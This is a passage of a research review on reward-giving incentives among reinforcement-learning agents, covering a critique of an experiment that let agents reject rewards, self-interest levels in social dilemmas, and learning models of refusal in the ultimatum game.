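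### Acceptable payments and fair ones

The *participation constraint* is the condition that an agent gets at least as much by accepting an arrangement as by refusing it. Chelărescu similarly calls an incentive fair if it at least covers the recipient's opportunity cost, which is what the recipient gives up by accepting. But the giver has a participation constraint too, and the two constraints together determine which payments both agents can accept.

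In the two-player Escape Room, let V be the reward at the door and c the payment for pulling the lever. Each agent can get 0 by staying put, so the constraints are:

recipient: c − 1 ≥ 0

giver: V − c ≥ 0

Any payment from 1 to V is therefore acceptable to both.

| | Door pays 10 | Door pays 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable payments | 1 to 10 | 1 to 1.1 |
| Joint gain from cooperating | 9 | 0.1 |
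| Payment that splits the gain equally | 5.5 | 1.05 |
| Acceptable share of the payments LIO can make (0 to 2) | 50% | 5% |

A payment of exactly 1 meets the recipient's constraint but leaves the whole joint gain of 9 to the giver. That payment would be fair by Chelărescu's standard, but an equal split would require a payment of 5.5 in the original game. LIO caps payments at 2, so the recipient can never get more than 1 of the joint gain.

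The baseline matters here too. If the alternative to cooperating in the original game is the −1 that independent learners get, the acceptable range widens to 0 to 11. Working for nothing is then acceptable, so its exploitation score is 0.

Lowering the door reward to 1.1 makes exploitation measurable, but it also leaves only a narrow range of payments that both agents can accept. A giver that pays less than 1 exploits the worker, and one that pays more than 1.1 takes a loss. Random refusals narrow this range further if refused payments are lost. As in the job example, the minimum payment rises to 1/(1 − q), where q is the probability of refusal. Once q is above about 9%, this minimum exceeds 1.1 and no payment is acceptable to both agents. When the door pays 10, q would have to exceed 90% for this to happen, provided that payments have no cap. Failure to cooperate in the modified game is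 therefore weak evidence about games with more to share.

### How much reward must change hands

A different approach is to ask how much reward agents must share before cooperation becomes the best choice for each of them. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, answer this for agents that agree in advance to share a fixed proportion of their rewards. Each of n agents keeps a fraction s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

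reward of i after sharing = s · Rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · Σⱼ Rⱼ

where the sum runs over the other agents. The *self-interest level* is the largest s at which every agent prefers to cooperate, whatever the others do. It lies between 1/n, where each agent gives everyone's reward equal weight, and 1, where agents share nothing. A low level means that cooperation requires a lot of sharing.

In the prisoner's dilemma used throughout this literature, defecting raises an agent's own reward by 1 and lowers the other agent's by 2. An agent therefore prefers to cooperate if s · 1 is less than (1 − s) · 2, which gives a self-interest level of 2/3.

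The same reasoning applies to the worker in the Escape Room. It pulls the lever if its share of the door reward outweighs its part of the cost:

(1 − s) · V > s · 1

This holds if s is below V/(V + 1). The agents can keep almost 91% of their rewards when the door pays 10, but only about 52% when it pays 1.1. The second figure is barely above the 50% minimum for two agents, for the same reason that the range of payments is narrow.

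For games too complex to solve by hand, Willis and colleagues estimate the level by experiment. They first train agents selfishly, then increase sharing in stages until the group's total reward is statistically no worse than the best they measured. In Commons Harvest, a seven-agent game similar to Lupu and Precup's apple-gathering one, the estimate was between 0.29 and 0.33. The average total was 295 when agents kept 33% of their rewards and 540 when they kept 29%. In a seven-agent version of Cleanup, the estimate was between 0.25 and 0.29. These are rough figures from five runs each. A third game, Externality Mushrooms, did not benefit from sharing. It was not a social dilemma under their definition, because the total was highest when one agent defected.

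Sharing rewards in Cleanup led one agent to clean full-time, gathering no apples and relying on its share of the others' rewards. If agents keep 25% of their rewards and share the rest, and the other six gather equally, the cleaner receives about 86% as much as each of them. The others cannot cut its income once it has learned to clean, because they committed to sharing beforehand.

Equal sharing is wasteful when only some agents contribute to another's success. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) compares it with transfers that can differ between pairs of agents. In one family of games, each agent's cooperation benefits only one other agent. If each agent shares only with the one that helps it, the proportion of its reward it can keep stays the same as the group grows, whereas with equal sharing that proportion falls towards zero.

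The self-interest level shows how strongly a game's rewards work against cooperation, and therefore how much the agents depend on payments that someone might later withdraw. It does not measure exploitation, because it does not show whether a particular agent would do better by refusing to share.

### Deception and manipulation

A giver might also mislead its recipient. *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021), a review of the risks, considers agents that hide their intentions or persuade others that a poor strategy is in their interest. For example, an agent in an apple-gathering game could reward the others for exploring less and keep most of the apples for itself. The review has no experiments of its own and relies largely on risks that other researchers had noted, such as Yang and colleagues' warning that agents might misuse incentives.

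Deception and exploitation can occur separately. One definition of deception in the review is "false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". A LIO agent that gives rewards of 2 for a while and then 0.5 has communicated nothing false, since each reward was real and the agent never promised to continue. The recipient is still worse off, so detecting lies would not be enough to protect it.

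A recipient's knowledge can affect how well others treat it. *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026) describes experiments in which a well-informed agent learned to send signals to a decision-making agent. The signals served the decision-maker's interests more when it could observe its surroundings well, and the sender's more when the decision-maker could not. These agents influenced each other with information rather than payments. A recipient of incentives may be vulnerable for a similar reason, though, if it cannot tell what its work is worth or how long the payments will last.

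Experiments with simulated robots show that manipulation can also damage a whole group. In *PIMbot* (2023), Nikkhoo and colleagues noted that LIO recipients do not check the incentives they receive, and showed that a hostile agent could use this to stop the others from cooperating. An extended version, published in 2026, found that a newer method based on reciprocity was also vulnerable to manipulation. A hostile agent may gain nothing from the others' work, so its harm can go beyond exploitation.

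Chelărescu's review suggests that agents could learn to reject incentives based on the giver's reputation. This might help against a giver known to cut incentives or disrupt the group, but it would help less against one that has always given generous incentives and is about to stop.

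## The experiment that added a reject-reward action

In his 2021 thesis, Chelărescu tested whether letting LIO agents refuse incentives would protect them from exploitation. In the one game where he tried it, both exploitation and cooperation ended. He concluded that rejecting rewards from others "usually leads to failure of cooperation". The experiment is too small to support a claim that broad, and several features of its design could have caused the failure.

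### The design

Chelărescu took LIO with its default settings and gave each agent one more action:

new set of actions = ordinary actions ∪ {reject-reward}

An agent that takes the reject-reward action discards every incentive sent to it at that step, so they don't affect its next policy update. The givers still bear the full cost. He chose this design because it was the simplest he could test with limited time and resources. He modelled it on a baseline from Yang and colleagues in which agents give each other rewards through an extra action.

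He hoped that through exploration, a recipient might discover that rejecting early incentives led to a better policy later in the episode, and a giver whose incentives were refused might learn to offer at least the recipient's opportunity cost. The design gives the recipient no rule for which incentives to refuse, and it gives the giver no information about the smallest incentive that would be enough.

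Under the default settings for the two-agent Escape Room, each agent starts out acting at random half the time. That share falls to a tenth over the first 1,000 episodes and stays there.

### Exploitation and cooperation ended together

Chelărescu used the modified Escape Room, in which the door is worth 1.1 and his measure counts unpaid work as exploitation. He trained each pair of agents for about 100,000 time steps.

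| Agents | Behaviour at the end | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | Both stay at the start | 0 and 0 |
| LIO | One goes to the door, the other pulls the lever | Positive at the door, below 0 at the lever |
| LIO with reject-reward | Both stay at the start | 0 and 0 |

In the LIO run, one agent got the whole reward from the door, while the other continued to pull the lever after its incentives had stopped. A worker pulling the lever with no incentives would get −1 and its partner 1.1. When this cooperation ended, the worker gained 1 by returning to the start and its partner lost 1.1, so the pair's total fell by only 0.1.

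Since an unpaid worker has nothing to refuse, refusal can only have made a difference earlier, while the agent was still learning from payments to pull the lever. Agents also seem to have suffered larger losses during training when they could refuse. The plot of returns runs from about −6 to 4, compared with −2 to 1 for ordinary LIO, and the plot of exploitation extends to 4 instead of 2.

### In Cleanup, the giver lost out

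Chelărescu also trained ordinary LIO agents, without the reject-reward action, in Cleanup. One agent cleaned the river while the other harvested apples and gave the cleaner rewards. The cleaner's return was about +100 and the harvester's about −60, while independent learners got about +5 each. The division of labour was also unstable, as the cleaner stopped cooperating whenever the harvester reduced those rewards to avoid a loss.

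By Chelărescu's measure, the harvester's exploitation was 5 − (−60) = 65 and the cleaner's was 0. A reject-reward action would not have helped the harvester, because its losses came from the rewards it gave, not from any it received. Chelărescu recognised this and did not test the action in Cleanup.

He attributes the harvester's loss to its failure to learn a fair incentive. LIO's default settings suggest, more specifically, that the harvester gave the cleaner the maximum reward at every step. An episode of Cleanup lasts 50 steps, and an agent can give at most 2 per step, so it can give at most 100 per episode, which equals the cleaner's return. If the cleaner gathered no apples, the harvester gave away the full 100 and collected about 40 apples, which leaves it with 40 − 100 = −60.

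LIO's cost weight in Cleanup was so small that payments of 100 reduced the objective of the harvester's incentive function by only 0.01, and its policy ignored the cost altogether, so it had almost no reason to stop paying. Sun, Pieroth and colleagues point out in *On Learning Stable Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Paid Incentives* that LIO agents can therefore create new value by giving incentives, whereas in a market they could only transfer it. Chelărescu's figures deduct payments in full, so they include a loss that the harvester was barely trained to avoid.

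On the same assumptions, a test of refusal would have had more room for error in Cleanup than in the modified Escape Room. The harvester could give the cleaner anywhere from 5 to 35 in reward per episode and leave both agents at least as well off as independent learners. That range covers 30% of the rewards LIO can give, compared with 5% in the modified Escape Room.

### From one result to a general claim

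Chelărescu does not set out his argument formally, but his conclusion requires four premises:

1. LIO agents cooperate in the modified Escape Room when they cannot refuse incentives.
2. They fail to cooperate there when they have a reject-reward action.
3. They fail because they refuse incentives.
4. Refusal would have the same effect in most other games.

The evidence from the Escape Room is thin. Chelărescu plots a single learning curve for each agent and does not report the number of runs. The reject-reward action is an ordinary action, like the reward-giving actions that solved the original game in only some of Yang and colleagues' runs. Its results may vary just as much, so one failure would not show what usually happens.

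Ordinary LIO is not entirely stable either. *LOPT* (2023) compared LIO with its own method, which taxes agents for harming others and rewards them for helping. In the original Escape Room, LIO came close to the best result, but its performance fluctuated, which the paper links to betrayal. In Cleanup, LIO failed to learn efficient behaviour when agents could rotate, which Yang and colleagues had not allowed.

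The default settings may also have suited the new experiment poorly. Yang and colleagues had tuned the exploration and learning rates separately for each algorithm, in a game where the door reward was 10. Chelărescu kept those values even though the reward was different and the agents had an extra action. The cap on incentives stayed at 2, which was a fifth of the old door reward but almost twice the new one. Altmann and colleagues showed that LIO is sensitive to the scale of payoffs, which also makes it risky to reuse settings across games.

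The results also do not show that refusing incentives caused the failure. Chelărescu reports returns and exploitation, but not how often the agents used the reject-reward action. Two agents that stay at the start may be refusing good offers, or they may never have learned to make any. A control run with an extra action that does nothing could help distinguish these explanations. If cooperation failed there too, the larger set of actions would be a more likely cause than refusal.

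The claim that this "usually" happens has the least support, because Chelărescu tested refusal in only one game, where the range of acceptable payments was unusually narrow. He did not test it in the original Escape Room, where the agents have far more to share.

### Two readings of the action

Chelărescu describes the reject-reward action in two incompatible ways. In the formal definition, it is added to the set of ordinary actions, so an agent that rejects incentives does nothing else at that step. In the conclusion, it is "taken together with a regular environment action". The baseline that inspired the action works the second way, since its agents choose a movement and a reward to give at the same time.

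The table compares the two versions in the two-agent Escape Room. It assumes that agents choose at random, as they largely do early in training, and that an agent stays where it is if rejecting replaces its normal action.

| | No rejection | Rejecting replaces a normal action | Rejecting accompanies a normal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices at each step | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Can an agent pull the lever and refuse payment? | No | No | Yes |
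| Chance that one agent goes to the door while the other pulls the lever and accepts payment | 22% | 12.5% | 11% |

Either version makes this useful experience about half as common, which could slow learning or stop it before refusal has served any purpose.

If rejecting replaces a normal action, it is hardly different from staying put. Either way, the agent does no work and gets essentially no payment, because LIO givers learn to pay almost nothing for idleness. Rejecting would therefore give a worker no new protection, and any failure to cooperate would be due more to a redundant idle option than to refusal.

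If rejecting accompanies a normal action, an agent can pull the lever and reject the reward for doing so. This happens often at first because an agent choosing at random rejects half of all rewards. At that rate, even LIO's maximum reward only just offsets, on average, what the agent loses by pulling the lever.

### Charging for refused payments

Chelărescu charged givers for incentives that recipients discarded. How much this matters depends on whether the giver's incentive function takes the reject-reward action as an input, which he does not specify.

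If the giver's incentive function receives the recipient's decision to accept or reject as input, the giver can learn to offer no reward whenever the recipient rejects. Refusals would then reduce the giver's own reward very little, even under a rule that penalizes it for them. If the function does not receive this input, the giver has to offer rewards without knowing whether the recipient will accept.

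If the recipient refuses a fraction q of payments at random, a slightly higher payment affects its learning only when it accepts, so the benefit to the giver is multiplied by 1 − q. If the giver can withhold payment from a rejecting agent, or gets refused payments back, its cost is multiplied by the same factor and the balance between cost and benefit does not change. But if the giver pays without knowing whether the recipient will refuse, and loses refused payments, its cost stays the same. It then has a reason to pay less for all work, including work for which the recipient would have accepted payment.

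Even without refusal, the cost of incentives can prevent stable cooperation. Sun and colleagues studied a version of LIO for the prisoner's dilemma in which each agent's payments come out of its own reward. They proved that two agents that start out identical will sustain mutual cooperation if:

β · (R − S)/(1 − γ) ≥ 1

As before, β is the policies' learning rate, γ the discount factor, and R and S the payoffs for mutual cooperation and for cooperating with a defector. If the condition fails, the probability of cooperating does not converge to 1, because a giver whose partner already cooperates can increase its own return by giving a smaller incentive. If the partner learns slowly, each reduction has little immediate effect on the partner's behaviour, so the giver keeps reducing the incentive.

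With the usual payoffs, R − S is 2. If γ is 0.99, the learning rate must be at least 0.005, which is five times the rate that Yang and colleagues used for LIO in this game. If agents randomly refuse half of all payments and the giver loses the refused payments, paying brings half the benefit and the required learning rate doubles to 0.01. If the giver gets the refused payments back, the required rate stays at 0.005.

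This theorem shows that charging givers for their payments can undermine cooperation by itself, and that charging them for refused payments makes the problem worse. It does not apply directly to the Escape Room, where the agents take on different roles. Chelărescu's experiment lets agents refuse payments but still charges the givers, so it cannot separate the effect of refusal from the effect of the charge. A second run that returned refused payments to the givers would have helped.

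### How reliable must the recipient be?

A hypothetical example, not taken from the thesis, shows how much the door reward matters. Suppose the giver commits a payment of 1 in advance and goes to the door. If the recipient accepts, it pulls the lever and the giver gets the door reward V. If the recipient refuses, it does not pull the lever, and the giver loses 1 for going to a closed door.

Let a be the probability that the recipient accepts. The giver breaks even or better if:

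refused payments lost: a · (V − 1) − (1 − a) · 2 ≥ 0, so a ≥ 2/(V + 1)

refused payments returned: a · (V − 1) − (1 − a) · 1 ≥ 0, so a ≥ 1/V

| Door reward | Acceptance needed if refused payments are lost | Acceptance needed if they are returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 95% | 91% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% |

When the door's reward is 1.1, the giver gains only 0.1 from each success and loses 2 from each refusal if the incentive it gave is lost, so it needs 20 successes to make up for one refusal. When the door's reward is 10, one success more than makes up for four refusals.

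LIO's default exploration makes the 95% figure impossible to reach, because agents act at random a tenth of the time even after training. A recipient that has fully learned to pull the lever and accept the incentive does so only about 92% of the time with six choices at each step, and 92.5% with four. A giver in the modified game would therefore make a net loss on average if refused incentives were lost, and would barely break even if they were returned. In the original game, the same recipient would be far more reliable than necessary.

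The example also shows why exploitation could persist in the modified game when fair rewards could not. A giver that offers no reward can tolerate an unreliable partner, because it loses nothing on average as long as the partner pulls the lever at least 1/(V + 1) of the time, or about 48% when the door's reward is 1.1.

The required rates of acceptance would be lower in the real game than in this single attempt. An episode lasts up to five steps, and a giver that has already reached the door can wait there without penalty in case the other agent pulls the lever later. LIO agents also choose how much reward to give after they observe the recipient's action. Even with these differences, the gain from each success would remain 90 times as large in the original game as in the modified one.

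### A rejection function that looks ahead

Chelărescu proposed a remedy but did not build it. He suggested that recipients should look ahead when they decide what to reject, as LIO givers do when they set payments. In place of an ordinary reject-reward action, each recipient would have a separate rejection function, trained in four steps:

1. The agents play an episode, and the recipient's rejection function determines which incentives it accepts.
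2. The recipient updates its policy using only those incentives.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. The recipient adjusts its rejection function in the direction that would have made its return in the new episode higher.

Chelărescu gives only a verbal outline. In the notation used earlier for LIO, with ρⱼ for the parameters of recipient j's rejection function, the last step would follow:

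∂(return of j)/∂ρⱼ = (∂θ′ⱼ/∂ρⱼ) · (∂(return of j)/∂θ′ⱼ)

The first factor is the effect of acceptance on the recipient's learning, and the second is the effect of that learning on its later return. Computing the first factor requires acceptance to vary smoothly, for example as a probability or as a fraction of the payment. The recipient has an advantage over the giver here because it knows its own parameters and update rule.

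A rejection function could also give the giver better information. Let z(p) be the share of a payment p that the recipient accepts. If the giver raises p slightly, the payment that actually reaches the recipient changes at the rate:

z + p · (change in z per unit of p)

The reject-reward action probably leaves only the first term, because agents choose their actions before they learn how much the giver will offer. If the recipient accepts 10% of payments whatever their size, the rate is 0.1 and the giver has little reason to offer more. If z is instead 10% at a payment of 0.9 and rises by 0.02 for each extra 0.01 offered, the rate is 0.1 + 0.9 · 2 = 1.9, and the giver gets a strong signal to raise its offer.

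Whether the recipient can learn to cooperate depends on which return it tries to increase. If it counts only rewards from the environment, it will learn to refuse every incentive to pull the lever, because pulling it always lowers that return by 1. The design itself would then prevent cooperation. If the recipient also counts the incentives it accepts, it can agree to pull the lever when the incentive is large enough.

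Looking ahead by one update may also not be far enough, because a LIO giver cuts its payments gradually over many updates. While the payment is still 1.5, accepting it makes the recipient better off in the next episode, so a one-step calculation shows no reason to refuse. Once the payment has fallen to 0.5, refusing it raises the net loss from the work from 0.5 to 1, and the recipient unlearns the habit twice as fast. By then, however, the habit may be so strong that unlearning it is still very slow.

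Yang and colleagues suggested that givers could look further ahead by calculating the effect of several recipient updates in a row while holding the incentive function fixed. This would not help a recipient, because holding the function fixed would ignore the cuts in rewards that lead to exploitation. The recipient would need a model of how the giver's rewards will change. Chelărescu notes that research on theory of mind, in which agents model what other agents know and intend, could become relevant if both sides look ahead.

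Such a model would need an estimate of what the giver earns, which the recipient may not be able to observe. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) studies a related problem, in which agents can see what happens to others but not the rewards others receive. They estimate those rewards by applying their own reward function to the others' situations. This sometimes works as well as knowing the true rewards, but not always. It might work well for a recipient in the Escape Room, because both agents would value the open door equally.

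### Later research

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the reject-reward experiment or a test of look-ahead rejection. Researchers have continued to use LIO as a comparison. For example, *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (2023) ran it on the smaller Cleanup map.

The closest later test is the Escape Room experiment by Nikkhoo and colleagues. Cooperation survived even though one agent ignored all incentives, but that agent did not have to learn when to refuse them.

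Other research suggests that agents may be able to resist exploitation without a rejection function. In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024), an agent called a Reciprocator keeps a running balance of how another agent's actions have affected its expected return. An extra internal reward encourages it to respond in ways that make cooperation worthwhile for the other agent. Reciprocators led purely selfish learners into mutually beneficial behaviour and resisted exploitation by agents that calculate how others will learn. They used ordinary reinforcement learning rather than the two-level optimisation that Chelărescu proposed.

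## Why a reward-seeking agent would turn down a reward

Chelărescu hoped that recipients would discover through exploration when refusing an incentive benefits them, but within a single encounter it never does. Suppose the environment gives the recipient a reward of r for its last action, and a giver adds an incentive of p, which cannot be negative. The recipient gets r + p if it accepts and r if it refuses. Accepting therefore *weakly dominates* refusing, meaning it is never worse and sometimes better.

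A simple learner should therefore drift towards accepting. If a recipient accepts with probability a, which depends on a single policy parameter through the logistic function, the average policy gradient update is:

change in parameter = β · a(1 − a) · p

This is never negative, so each payment makes the recipient more likely to accept the next one. The drift toward accepting is weak when payments are small and stops when nobody offers any.

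Refusing a reward can benefit the recipient only by changing its own later habits or the giver's later offers. Suppose a giver offers a reward of 2 per episode for work that lowers the recipient's own reward by 1, then stops after 100 episodes, and the recipient keeps working for another 300 episodes before it unlearns the habit. The recipient gains 100 and then loses 300, for a total of −200, whereas it would have got 0 by refusing from the start and staying idle. But a learner that adjusts to each episode's return moves towards accepting for 100 episodes before it suffers any loss, and by then the giver has stopped offering a reward it could refuse.

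### Withholding the work

The other way refusal can benefit the recipient is by making the giver offer more. As the job example showed, if a refused payment goes back to the giver and the recipient works anyway, refusing only saves the giver money, so the giver has no reason to offer more.

If the recipient instead refuses an offer of 2 and stays idle, it gives up a gain of 1 per episode and the giver gives up a gain of 8. Suppose the recipient stays idle for 30 episodes, until the giver raises its offer to 5. Over those 30 episodes, the recipient gives up 30 and the giver gives up 240. The recipient then earns 3 more per episode than it would have from the offer of 2, so it breaks even after 10 more episodes.

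The recipient has less bargaining power when there is less to share. In the modified Escape Room, where the door is worth 1.1, an incentive of 1.05 leaves each agent with a gain of 0.05, so both lose the same amount if the recipient withholds the work.

An agent can turn down a reward without a separate action for refusing. If the giver rewards only completed work, the recipient can refuse by staying idle. A separate refusal action matters more when the reward comes in advance, or when accepting an offer commits the recipient to something.

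Holding out is also hard to learn because the agent gives up reward immediately and benefits only after the other agent has learned. Ordinary learners struggle to give useful incentives for the same reason.

### Learning to refuse in the ultimatum game

In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Refusing therefore always has the same effect as withholding the work in the job example. That example becomes an ultimatum game over the joint gain of 9 if the recipient sees a binding offer first and works only if it accepts.

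In the ultimatum game, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, apart from small differences due to rounding, is for the proposer to offer as little as possible and the responder to accept. But *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) summarises many experiments in which most proposers offered 40–50% of the sum and about half of responders refused offers below 30%. A sense of fairness could explain this behaviour, though several models show that players who respond only to their own payoffs can also keep refusing low offers for a long time.

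Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, used one of the simplest possible learning rules. Their players divide a sum of 10. The proposer demands between 1 and 9 for itself, and the responder sets the highest demand it will accept. Each player has a number, called a propensity, for each of its nine strategies, and picks a strategy with a probability proportional to its propensity. After each round, it updates the strategy it used:

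new propensity = old propensity + payoff

Suppose each player's propensities start equal and add up to 10, so each strategy has a probability of 11%. The table shows how one round changes the probability that each player will repeat its strategy.

| What happens | Proposer | Responder |
|---|---|---|
| The proposer demands 9; the responder accepts up to 9 | 11% → 53% | 11% → 19% |
| The proposer demands 9; the responder accepts up to 5 | No change | No change |
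| The proposer demands 5; the responder accepts up to 5 | 11% → 41% | 11% → 41% |

The responder learns little from accepting a demand of 9, because it gets only 1. It learns much more from the fair division in the last row, which teaches it a strategy of refusing any demand above 5. Generous proposers therefore reinforce the habit of refusing greedy ones, even in rounds where the responder accepts.

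Proposers have much more at stake. A proposer that demands 9 gets either 9 or nothing, while a moderate demand reliably brings in about half the sum. According to Roth and Erev, proposers therefore give up very high demands faster than responders learn to accept them. As high demands become rare, responders have even fewer chances to learn that accepting earns more than rejecting.

Their simulations show how long this can last. In one version of the model, players dropped any strategy whose probability fell below 1%. After 100,000 rounds, 9 was the most likely demand in only 5 of 100 runs with random starting propensities. A second version kept every strategy available by sharing 5% of each payoff with neighbouring strategies. It also shrank all propensities by 0.1% per round so that recent experience counted for more. After 100,000 rounds, the most likely demand was 8 in 80 runs and 9 in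 12. When the researchers continued five runs to a million rounds, all five reached 9.

Refusal eventually disappears in the second version of the model, but far too slowly to affect the results of a human experiment. Roth and Erev compared their model with sessions in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States, where each subject played ten rounds against different opponents. In the last round, the most common demand was still half the sum in the United States and Slovenia, and 60% in Israel. Demands changed just as little in simulations that started from each country's early choices. In the first version of the model, the average demand was between 5.1 and 5.8 after 1,000 rounds.

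### When the same learning rule ends refusal

In some games with a lopsided equilibrium, players learn to stop refusing. Roth and Erev also studied the Best Shot game, in which two players decide in turn how much to contribute to something they both use, and only the larger contribution counts. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, the first player contributes nothing and earns $3.70, while the second makes the only contribution and earns $0.42. The second player could refuse by contributing nothing, which would leave both with zero, but second players increasingly gave in. When everyone knew both players' payoffs, all the first players had learned to contribute nothing before the tenth round, and the simulations moved in the same direction.

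The difference comes from how much the first player can earn by being generous. In the Best Shot game, a first player that pays for everything itself earns only $0.42, so contributing nothing is better as long as the second player gives in more than 0.42/3.70, or 11%, of the time. In the ultimatum game, demanding 9 instead of 5 pays only if responders accept more than 5/9, or 56%, of the time. Refusals therefore have to be about twice as common in the Best Shot game as in the ultimatum game to make greed unprofitable.

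The same calculation applies to paid work. A giver chooses between a low payment l, which the recipient may refuse, and a higher payment h, which it will surely accept. If the work is worth V to the giver and refusal means that the recipient stays idle, the higher payment is better for the giver once the probability of refusal exceeds:

(h − l)/(V − l)

In the original Escape Room, where the door is worth 10, the recipient can raise the reward from 1.5 to 2 by refusing 0.5/8.5, or about 6%, of the time. In the modified version, raising it from 1.01 to 1.05 requires refusing 44% of the time. Occasional refusals can win the recipient a small raise if the giver still keeps most of a large gain.

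Competition between givers can help a recipient more than refusing offers does. In Roth and Erev's third game, nine buyers each made an offer for an object that was worth the same to all of them and nothing to its seller. By the tenth round, bidding had pushed the price to the top of the range in all four countries. Sellers could refuse the best offer, but none ever did.

### Noise keeps refusal alive

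A readiness to refuse can also last because nothing tests it. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, studied two large populations, one of proposers and one of responders, in which strategies with above-average payoffs spread. In their simplest version, a high offer gives both players 2. A low offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if the responder accepts, and nothing to either if it refuses. Let x be the share of proposers who make high offers and y the share of responders who would accept low ones. Then:

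rate of change of x = x(1 − x)(2 − 3y)

rate of change of y = y(1 − y)(1 − x)

High offers spread when y is below 2/3, that is, when more than a third of responders would refuse a low offer. The rate in the second equation is never negative, so responders move towards accepting low offers, in line with weak dominance. But they move more slowly when they face fewer low offers. If y is 0.5, the rate is 0.125 when half of proposers make low offers and 0.0025 when only 1% do. Once nearly everyone makes high offers, a responder that would refuse a low one loses almost nothing.

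Without mistakes, this process can stop at a point where every offer is high and more than a third of responders would still refuse a low one. Gale and colleagues added noise to both populations to test whether such a point survives occasional mistakes. In each population, a small fraction of players confuse the game with another and pick a random strategy. Noise among proposers produces low offers, and responders who face them learn to accept. Noise among responders pushes them towards an even split between accepting and refusing, which is enough refusal to keep high offers profitable.

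When proposers and responders both have very low noise levels, high offers can last only if responders are more than about 5.8 times as noisy as proposers. If they are ten times as noisy, the equations have a stable point at which nearly all offers are high and about 47% of responders would refuse a low one. Below the threshold of about 5.8, the population always ends up with low offers that responders accept.

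The researchers also simulated a game with a sum of 40 and offers from 1 to 40. The table shows the most common offer once the populations had settled.

| Noise among proposers | Responders: 0.1 | Responders: 0.01 | Responders: 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 9 | 9 | 7 |

Gale and colleagues suggest that responders may be noisier because a responder facing a low offer has little to gain from choosing well and so is less attentive. When the researchers started from evenly mixed populations and let the noise in each depend on what was at stake, the most common offer was 9 at every setting they tried.

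LIO agents have no such built-in difference, because their default exploration is the same for every agent, whatever is at stake. The closest cases in the table have equal noise on both sides and an offer of 7, or about 18% of the sum. In the simpler game with two offers, equal noise leads to low offers. LIO agents also learn by a different rule, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

Gale and colleagues stress that the exact offers mean little, because they change with the kind of mistakes players make. If a low offer in the two-offer game gave the proposer 5 instead of 3, proposers would still do better making it even if half the responders refused, since half of 5 is more than the 2 they get from a high offer. Low offers would then win whatever the relative noise levels. The researchers also expect random shocks to bring about the subgame-perfect equilibrium eventually, though perhaps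 only after a very long time.

### When others learn what a responder accepts

In the explanation so far, refusal survives because players are slow to unlearn it. Refusing can also benefit a responder directly if it affects how others treat that responder later. Nowak and colleagues modelled this in a population whose members play both roles. Each member offers p as proposer and accepts no less than q as responder.

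In a simplified version of the game, proposers offer either 0.4 or 0.1 out of a total of 1. Some players make high offers and refuse low ones, while others make high offers but would accept low ones. If proposers know nothing about responders, both types earn 1 in total from playing each role once, whichever of the two they meet. Being willing to refuse therefore gives no advantage, and the share of players who would refuse drifts at random. Once enough players would accept low offers, players who make low offers spread, until everyone makes and accepts them.

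Now suppose proposers sometimes find out that a responder accepts low offers, and on average offer such responders 0.3 instead of 0.4. When the two types meet, the one that refuses low offers gets 0.7 as proposer and 0.4 as responder, for a total of 1.1. The other gets 0.6 and 0.3, for a total of 0.9. Refusing low offers now has an advantage even though neither player has refused an offer. Against players who make and accept low offers, the fair type takes over if it starts with more than 30% of the population.

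In the full simulations, each of 100 players played about 50 rounds per generation in each role. A fraction of the population learned of each accepted offer, and proposers used what they knew to offer less. Players left offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and offspring inherited p and q with small random changes. When no one learned of past offers, both p and q settled near zero. As more players learned of each offer, both rose towards half the sum.

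These simulations required a player to demand no more as responder than it kept for itself as proposer. Without this limit, proposers who know each responder's exact minimum end up offering almost everything, which reverses the game's usual outcome. The same happens in the job example when the recipient commits in advance to refuse anything below 9.

Nowak and colleagues conclude that without such information, every evolutionary mechanism leads to low offers and low demands. This is too strong, because Gale and colleagues found stable exceptions and Roth and Erev found very long delays. The difference may be partly because p and q mutate equally in Nowak and colleagues' simulations, so responders are no noisier than proposers.

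With two fixed agents, the recipient should be able to establish a reputation easily, since the giver can observe its every choice. Refusal must also depend on the size of the offer, which is harder. This is impossible if the recipient has to choose before it sees the payment, as Chelărescu's agents probably had to when cooperation failed.

### People who can refuse side payments

Human experiments show that many people refuse payments that would leave them better off, and that payments can still help. In *Side-Payments and the Cost of Conflict*, Kimbrough and Sheremeta studied a game in which two people can fight over a prize at a cost to both. Before the conflict, one can offer the other a payment to settle. If the offers are binding, theory predicts that proposers will make them and responders accept, on terms that strongly favour the proposer.

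In the laboratory, responders refused 30% of binding offers, even though they were more equal than theory predicted. The payments still reduced conflict, and 87% of the efficiency gains came from conflicts that the pairs avoided altogether. Unlike refusing payment for work already done, refusing a settlement put pressure on the proposer because it brought back the risk of a costly fight.

Payments also helped when they were not binding, which theory did not predict. The gains were smaller, and 61% of them came from people spending less on the conflicts they did have. The experiment shows that payments can be useful despite frequent refusals. It doesn't show how much more useful they would have been if nobody could refuse, because measuring that would require a third group whose members had to accept every offer.

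Two experiments on the prisoner's dilemma come closer to that case. In *Preplay Contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (1999), Andreoni and Varian let each player make a binding promise to pay the other for cooperating. Charness, Fréchette and Qin used a similar design in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2007). Cooperation increased in both experiments. Subjects could not reject a promise, so the only way to turn down the money was to defect, which hurt the other player.

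### Language models as responders

Researchers have also put language models in these roles, usually through written prompts. The rewards the models earn don't change their parameters, so these experiments can show how a model responds to an offer, but not whether learning from rewards would preserve or remove its tendency to refuse.

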